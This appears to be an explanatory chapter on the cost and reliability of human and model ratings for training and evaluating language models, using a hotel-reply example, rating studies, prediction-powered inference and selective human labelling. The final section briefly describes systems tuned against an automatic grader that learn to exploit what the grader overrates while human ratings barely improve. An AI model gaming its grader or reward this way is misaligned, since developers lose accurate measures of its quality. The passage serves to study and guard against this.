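A rubric is a fixed cost, so its share of the total depends on how many ratings follow. Suppose a hotel manager who earns $50 an hour spends 20 hours defining cheerfulness, writing the rubric and running a pilot, at a cost of $1,000. If the hotel then buys 500 ratings, each taking one minute at $15 an hour, the ratings cost $125 and the rubric accounts for about 89% of the budget. With 10,000 ratings, the rubric adds 10 cents to the cost of each.

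This kind of saving is impossible when every task needs its own rubric. If a professional at $54 an hour took two hours to write a marking scheme for one task like those in *GDPval*, the scheme would cost $108, more than an average review. It would pay off only if reviewers used it for many attempts or it made each review much faster. Written examples have fixed costs too, because writers need a definition of the target and someone to check their first attempts.

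### Two studies priced

Diallo and colleagues paid each rater £7.50 to judge 48 texts, so each judgment of a text cost 15.6p. Each judgment consisted of seven slider scores, which works out at 2.2p per score. Asking only about joy would not have cut the cost of a judgment to a seventh, because the rater would still have had to read the text.

The 190 raters cost £1,425 in total, excluding any platform fees and the researchers' time. People who failed the screening test received 10p a minute, which probably added little. Ten raters scored each text, so each text's average score cost £1.56.

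At 15.6p per text, a hotel could afford a well-designed comparison of two models. It needed 127 replies per model to detect a difference of a third of a point, and rating them all once would cost about £40. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would cost about £110, and 0.1 points about £440. These figures assume that hotel replies take as long to rate as the texts in the study and that raters would accept the same pay. If raters were paid £15 an hour, the costs would slightly more than double.

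The flat fee also rewarded speed. Completion times ranged from 14 to 156 minutes, so the fastest person earned about £32 an hour and the slowest £2.90. Nakano and colleagues paid by the hour instead, which removes the reward for rushing but makes the developer pay for slow work.

Solaiman and Dennison trained GPT-3 to follow written positions on sensitive topics. They don't report pay or working times, so we have to assume both to estimate the study's cost. Suppose the professional writer took 45 minutes per answer, including revisions, at $50 an hour, and each rating took 2 minutes at $20 an hour.

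| Work | Number | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers for training | 80 | 60 | $3,000 |
| Ratings of one model | 360 | 12 | $240 |
| Ratings of three versions of the largest model | 1,080 | 36 | $720 |
| Ratings of all 24 models | 8,640 | 288 | $5,760 |

On these assumptions, the training data costs as much as testing 12 or 13 models. Even if each rating took 5 minutes and each example took only 20 minutes to write, testing one model would cost $600, compared with $1,333 for writing the examples. Under the original assumptions, halving the error in each category's average would require rating four times as many answers, which would raise the cost of testing to $960 per model.

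The $3,000 doesn't include a good deal of skilled work by the researchers, who wrote the 80 questions, drafted outlines for the answers on sensitive topics, and checked and corrected the other answers. They hired a professional because one of them had written the training examples in an earlier attempt, and the resulting model's answers were as substandard as her examples.

At the assumed rate, $3,000 would instead buy 4,500 ratings. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar number, 5,000, to make GPT-2's stories happier. However, their labelers only had to pick the happiest of four short continuations, and GPT-2 could already produce happy sentences by chance. If a model rarely opposes unhealthy standards of beauty, raters have few good answers to reward, so 80 carefully written examples are probably the better purchase.

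### Whether judging is easier than producing

The move from writing answers to comparing them rests on what Lambert calls a core intuition, that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert adds in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the book, that people can reliably identify the better of two answers long before they could write it.

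Judging is supposed to be easier than writing because a writer has to find one good answer among many possible ones, while a judge only has to notice a difference between two. A hotel manager who can't write a graceful apology may still recognise one immediately. "Easier" could mean that judging takes less skill or less time, and the evidence for the two differs.

The claim about skill is well supported where quality is easy to see. The researcher whose own examples produced a substandard model could tell that the results weren't good enough, although she hadn't been able to write better ones. Nakano and colleagues' labelers preferred the model's answers to human ones more than half the time, so they could recognise better answers than their own group typically wrote. A model trained to imitate the group's writing would not have learned that preference.

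For time, the evidence depends on how long people need to understand the task before they can either write or judge:

speed advantage of judging = (time to understand + writing time) / (time to understand + judging time)

If a hotel worker needs 15 seconds to read a guest's message, 3 minutes to write a reply and 20 seconds to judge one, then writing takes 195 seconds in total and judging takes 35, so judging is about 5.6 times as fast. This ratio falls towards 1 as the time to understand the task grows, because both totals include that time.

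| Task | Producing | Judging | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage, one comparison per reading (Wu and colleagues) | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.6 |
| Summary of a passage, three comparisons per reading (Wu and colleagues) | 6.5 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 3.6 |
| Answer with references (Nakano and colleagues) | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| Professional task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 3.7 |
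| Summary of a whole book (Wu and colleagues) | Over 13 hours | Over 12 hours | About 1.1 |

In the last row, labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and just over an hour to write a summary. Judging the summary properly also requires reading the book, so it saves less than a tenth of the time. This is why Wu and colleagues split books into passages. They estimated that the human time spent on 100,000 written summaries and comparisons of short texts would have been enough for summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

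#### Errors that a judge can't see

Splitting a task into parts makes judging faster but can hide mistakes from the judge. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labelers judged summaries against the text in front of them, so a labeler who didn't know the book could easily have approved this one.

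Factual accuracy is similarly hard to rate, because raters have to check claims that someone else chose. A rater can see in seconds that "Parking is free for all our guests!" is cheerful, but would have to contact the hotel to find out whether it is true. A receptionist writing the reply wouldn't need to check, because writers choose claims they can vouch for.

Nakano and colleagues decided that asking labelers to research each claim would be too difficult and subjective, so they had labelers judge whether a claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference. This made the task manageable, but it changed what the ratings measured, because a claim can have a reliable reference and still be false. Raters who are not given references may miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did when answers sounded assertive.

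Experts can disagree too. The professionals in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time. When new experts rated a sample of GPT-5's attempts that had lost to human work, they put the model's version ahead in about 23% of their ratings. Roughly 3% of the losing attempts were called catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. The time and cost savings from using a model don't account for such mistakes, and one that a reviewer misses could cost more than many hours of careful work.

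The claim that judging is easier than writing holds up well for tone. A reader's impression of cheerfulness is close to what the hotel wants to measure, the texts are short, and raters don't need to do any research. For adherence to a policy or factual accuracy, the hotel should time both rating and writing on about 20 items. It should also plant a few known errors among the replies to see how many its raters catch.

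### Ratings expire sooner than written examples

Comparisons teach a reward model to distinguish between the kinds of output that raters saw. At first, a hotel's raters may choose mostly between curt replies and friendly ones. After training, nearly all the replies are friendly, and the reward model has to distinguish friendly replies from gushing ones, which raters haven't yet compared. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the outputs change in this way. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and, before each round of training, gathered new ones on outputs from the latest version of the model being trained. It went through six such rounds for Llama 3.

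Unlike ratings, written examples don't depend on the current model's outputs, so a developer can reuse them. Lambert makes the same distinction and adds that buying written examples involves less time pressure. At Wu and colleagues' speeds, 2,000 comparisons take 60 hours and 2,000 written examples take 217. But six rounds of 2,000 new comparisons take 360 hours, while a developer could use the same written examples in every round.

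Old comparisons keep some of their value for training. Wu and colleagues trained on all the data they had collected, and Meta mixed in public comparisons of other models' outputs without seeing any harm. Test ratings go out of date more completely, because they apply only to the model that was tested. Solaiman and Dennison used the same 80 answers to train eight sizes of GPT-3, but each trained model needed its own 360 ratings. In *GDPval*, one set of human work was the standard for all seven models, but experts had to grade each model's attempts separately.

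Written examples can also go out of date. If the hotel starts charging for parking, it has to remove or correct every example that says parking is free. And once the model writes better replies than the staff do, training it to imitate their old replies may make it worse.

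## Using model graders to reduce the number of human ratings

A hotel that needs new test ratings for every version of its model could have another AI model, called a model grader, do most of the scoring. The grader can score thousands of replies for a few dollars, but it may mistake courtesy for gladness, as the hotel's raters did. The hotel still needs some human ratings to measure the error in the grader's scores and correct for it.

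### Model graders in studies of steering

Researchers who study activation steering, the technique Diallo and colleagues used to add emotions to texts, now rely heavily on model graders. They test many steering strengths on many prompts, which produces far more text than people could read.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steered language models towards 100 concepts, such as HTML attributes. Meta's Llama 3.3 sorted the outputs into normal answers without the concept, answers related to the concept, and nonsense. One experiment used five questions per concept at 625 combinations of settings, which implies 312,500 outputs for each configuration. One person checked 102 outputs using the grader's instructions and agreed with the grader on 94% of them.

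In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-nano sort 1.42 million outputs into similar classes. Three people checked 600 of them, and Cohen's kappa between the human and grader labels was 0.83. Kappa between GPT-5-nano and the more capable GPT-5.5 was only 0.74, so checking against the stronger model instead of people would have made the grader look less reliable.

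*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) used a model grader's coherence scores, from 0 to 100, to find the strongest steering that left the text coherent. The researchers measured tone and debating style with a classifier that read the model's activations, then compared its results with those of a grader that scored the texts from 0 to 10. The classifier and the grader agreed on which of two steering methods worked better in 10 of 15 cases. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 15% of the time, and the researchers had picked the cases where the classifier measured the largest differences. Diallo and colleagues provide better evidence because they correlated classifier scores with human scores.

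### What a check of 102 outputs can show

The percentages that Gao and colleagues report fit 96 matches and 6 mismatches. If the outputs were a random sample, the grader's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 97% (an error rate of 3% to 12%). The range is wider for individual labels. The person seems to have agreed with the grader on 21 of the 25 outputs it labeled normal, so the true agreement rate for that label could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%.

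These ranges include the uncertainty from checking only a sample of outputs, but not the uncertainty from relying on one person's judgment. A second person might draw the line between "related to the concept" and "unrelated" differently, as Plátek and colleagues' new raters did with trivial omissions.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a concept appears as steering gets stronger. If the grader misses faint traces of a concept, the concept will seem to appear at a higher strength than it does, even if the grader is right about nearly everything else. With 25 strengths, 102 checks provide only about four for each.

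Narrowing the margin of error to 2 percentage points at 94% accuracy would take about 540 random checks. Fan and colleagues used 600, which is enough for a similarly precise overall figure. If chance agreement was about 40%, the margin on their kappa is roughly 0.04 overall and about 0.10 for each of the six combinations of model and steering method, which had 100 checks apiece.

### The consistency and cost of human judges

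Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, argue that people are too inconsistent to be the standard for evaluating model graders. Their test, SAGE, requires no human labels. A grader compares every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders, and the researchers count how often its verdict changes with the order. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

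As a human baseline, twenty graduate students judged pairs of answers to 50 sampled questions. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so that nobody could answer from memory. The verdicts differed between orders for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for the best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human figures include disagreement between people, while the model was compared only with itself. A 33% disagreement rate isn't surprising, given that OpenAI's trained labelers disagreed on about 28% of summary comparisons.

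SAGE also reports the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking of the six answers consistent. For the students, the minimum was 6.5 out of 30 verdicts on hard questions. Pairs of answers with conflicting verdicts account for 5.0 of these changes, since each pair requires at least one, so circular preferences add only 1.5.

A grader can be consistent without being accurate. For example, one that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect consistency score. A model's verdicts changed 16.1% less often when it wrote a rubric once for each question and applied it to every pair of answers.

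Feng and colleagues estimate that repeating SAGE's checks with human experts would cost $81,981 and take 100 days, while a model needs less than $7 and an hour. They count 19,500 judgments, from 650 questions with 15 pairs each, judged in both orders. They assume 1,911 tokens (word fragments) per judgment, the average for the hard set, and a price of $0.0022 per token, based on earlier papers, which comes to $4.20 per judgment.

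The researchers estimate the time by assuming that people get through 260 tokens a minute, which comes to 2,389 hours. That is 100 days only if one person works around the clock. Twenty people working eight hours a day would finish in 15 days. But students in the researchers' own timing study took 10.4 minutes per hard comparison, not the assumed 7.35. At that speed and the same implied wage of $34 an hour, the ratings would cost about $116,000.

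The estimate also assumes that people would judge everything. A random sample of 50 questions would take 1,500 judgments and cost about $6,300 at the same rates.

### Correcting a grader with a few human ratings

A random sample of human ratings can correct the grader as well as check it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with many model predictions and still get a valid margin of error, however poor the predictions are. For an average score, the simplest version is

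estimate = average grader score on all outputs + average of (human score − grader score) on the rated outputs

Suppose a grader scores 2,000 hotel replies for cheerfulness, and people rate 100 of them, chosen at random.

| Scores | Average |
|---|---|
| Grader, all 2,000 replies | 4.30 |
| Grader, the 100 rated replies | 4.20 |
| People, the same 100 replies | 3.70 |

The estimate is 4.30 + (3.70 − 4.20) = 3.80. On the rated replies, the grader's scores average half a point higher than the human ratings, so the formula subtracts half a point from the grader's overall average. The result is slightly higher than the human average of 3.70 because the grader's scores suggest that the 100 rated replies happened to be a little less cheerful than the rest.

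A grader that added a point to every score would raise the first term by one and lower the second by one, leaving the estimate unchanged. More complicated biases also cancel on average. If the grader overrates polite but flat replies, a random sample will tend to contain such replies in their usual proportion, so the correction will account for them. This fails if the hotel picks the 100 replies by hand instead of at random.

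The formula corrects only the average, not the individual grader scores, so the hotel shouldn't use those scores to pick replies for training without further checks. Any mistake that the human raters share will also affect the estimate.

### How much the correction saves

Suppose single human ratings have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example with a large pool of raters, and the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with single human ratings. The average of 100 human ratings has a standard error of 0.100, while the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.087. It would take 131 human ratings to match that without the grader.

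If the correlation were zero, the combined estimate would have a standard error of 0.111, worse than ignoring the grader. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a version that avoids this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average grader score on the unrated outputs + average of (human score − λ × grader score) on the rated outputs

With λ at 0, this is the plain human average. The best λ moves towards 0 as the correlation weakens. When the grader has scored far more outputs than people have, and λ is at its best value,

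share of human ratings saved ≈ (correlation between human and grader scores)²

| Correlation | Share saved | Human ratings needed to match 100 without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19 |

When the hotel compares two models, it subtracts one model's score from the other's for each guest message, and the relevant correlation is between the human differences and the grader's differences. For comparisons of machine translation models, Gao, Sicilia and Shi calculated that the best automatic metrics saved 15.5% of human ratings for English-German and 13.5% for English-Russian. Metrics usually correlated less well with human ratings on differences than on single scores, probably because subtraction removes the effect of the text's difficulty, which influences both human and metric scores.

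A 15% reduction in ratings matters only when ratings are expensive. A hotel that needs 127 rated replies per model would need about 19 fewer, saving £3 at the rate Diallo and colleagues paid. The same reduction in the 1,980 expert reviews in *GDPval* would save about $25,000.

Relying on the grader alone would reduce the number of human ratings further, but the results would be much less accurate. In one of their tests, 95% intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the same scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

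Even the combined method can produce too many false alarms when the sample is very small. In simulations with 20 rated items, a standard test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 12% of the time. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, kept the rate close to 5%.

#### The limit set by human disagreement

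Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had found similarly small savings using about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. Automatic metrics, most of which counted overlapping words, reduced the cost of human rating by only 7–13%. The researchers traced this to two quantities:

data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

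Data efficiency is the number of human ratings needed without the metric divided by the number needed with it. An output's true score is the average score that a very large number of people would give it. The correlation between the metric and the true score is ρ. The ratio γ is the variance of different people's scores for the same output divided by the variance of the true scores across outputs.

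In the hotel example, γ is 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. Even a perfect grader, with ρ equal to 1, would have a data efficiency of 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67, which saves 40% of the ratings. This maximum saving equals the reliability of a single rating. Because the raters are noisy, a perfect grader would correlate with single ratings at only √0.40 = 0.63, so no grader could achieve the last two rows of the table above in this example.

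Chaganty and colleagues also proved that, if human judgments are independent of one another, no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a larger saving. Their values of γ ran from 0.36 to 1.23, so even a perfect metric would save only 45% to 74% of the ratings. With the metrics they had, noise-free ratings would have raised the saving to between 30% and 41%. Using a modern language model as the metric can raise ρ, but it does not reduce the raters' noise.

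Changing the task can reduce that noise. When crowdworkers edited summaries to fix them, instead of rating overall quality from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. But an edit cost $0.40 and a rating $0.15, so editing would have cost about 80% more for the same precision relative to the spread of true scores. Editing also measures how much work a text needs, rather than its overall quality.

### Sending only selected items to people

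A corrected average doesn't help with training data, because every item needs its own label. A developer can instead have a model label most items and send people the ones where human judgment is likely to matter most.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI replaced some human labels with GPT-4 labels in MultiPref, a set of more than 10,000 comparisons labelled by people and GPT-4. The researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and scored each model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then fitted a formula that predicted the score from which kinds of items had human labels in the mixture. They used the formula to compare many more mixtures and found one with about 37% human labels that beat the fully human dataset.

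Human ratings helped most on requests that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need human ratings and that the most complex may be as hard for people as for models. The 37% doesn't include the cost of learning which items to send to people, which required human labels for all of MultiPref, so a developer saves money only by reusing the formula on new data. The researchers tested it on other datasets and got similar results.

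Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a Microsoft project, needed far fewer human labels. A language model first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they calculate

margin = reward for the answer labelled better − reward for the answer labelled worse

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data, while a negative margin means the reward model scores the other answer higher, so the label may be wrong. The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative margins, have people label the pairs with the next-lowest margins, keep the labels with large positive margins, and train a new reward model. After several rounds on two public datasets, the labels were about as accurate as a fully human-labelled set, with people labelling only 6–7% of the pairs.

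This procedure finds labels that conflict with the grader's usual behaviour. If the grader consistently rates courteous replies above glad ones, the reward model will learn that pattern, and the wrong labels will have large positive margins. People check fewer than 0.1% of all pairs, drawn from those with large positive margins, to confirm that the grader broadly understands the task. If people disagreed with the grader on these pairs, Xu and colleagues would rewrite its instructions. A hotel with 5,000 pairs would check at most five this way, and should check more because so small a sample could easily miss a bias that affects one reply in ten.

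Items chosen for their difficulty also give a poor estimate of the grader's overall accuracy. Suppose the grader mislabels 5% of 900 easy replies and 40% of 100 hard ones. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, but a hotel that checks only the hard replies will measure 40%. To estimate an average, the hotel must either check a separate random sample or give each item a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

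### When people still have to rate

When the attribute is new, nobody knows how well the grader recognises it. Accuracy on other attributes is weak evidence, and even Gao and colleagues, who checked 100 concepts, used only about one output per concept. The hotel could start by having people rate 100 random replies and calculating the correlation with the grader's ratings. If the correlation were 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.34 and 0.63, so the grader might save between 11% and 40% of later ratings. The first 100 ratings also count towards the corrected average.

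When the target is contested, the hotel has to decide whose ratings will correct the grader. Crowd and expert verdicts differed on a third of the DICES conversations, for example, and correcting a grader with either group's labels would estimate only that group's opinion. If the hotel wants its guests' opinion, it can apply the same formula to the share of guests who find a reply insincere, but the grader's verdicts can't replace ratings from guests the hotel hasn't asked.

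Training a model against the grader makes earlier checks of the grader obsolete. Chaganty and colleagues recount that developers in a summarisation contest tuned their systems to a word-overlap score until the systems matched human summaries on it, while human ratings hardly improved. Suppose that before training, the hotel's grader averages 3.8 and human ratings average 3.6. After training, the grader averages 4.7. Subtracting the old gap of 0.2 gives an estimated human average of 4.5, but people may rate the new replies only 3.9, because the model has learned to write what the grader overrates.

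The hotel therefore needs a new random sample of human ratings after each round of training. It also needs one if it leaves the model unchanged but has the grader choose the best of 64 replies to each guest, because the chosen replies will tend to be ones the grader scores too highly.
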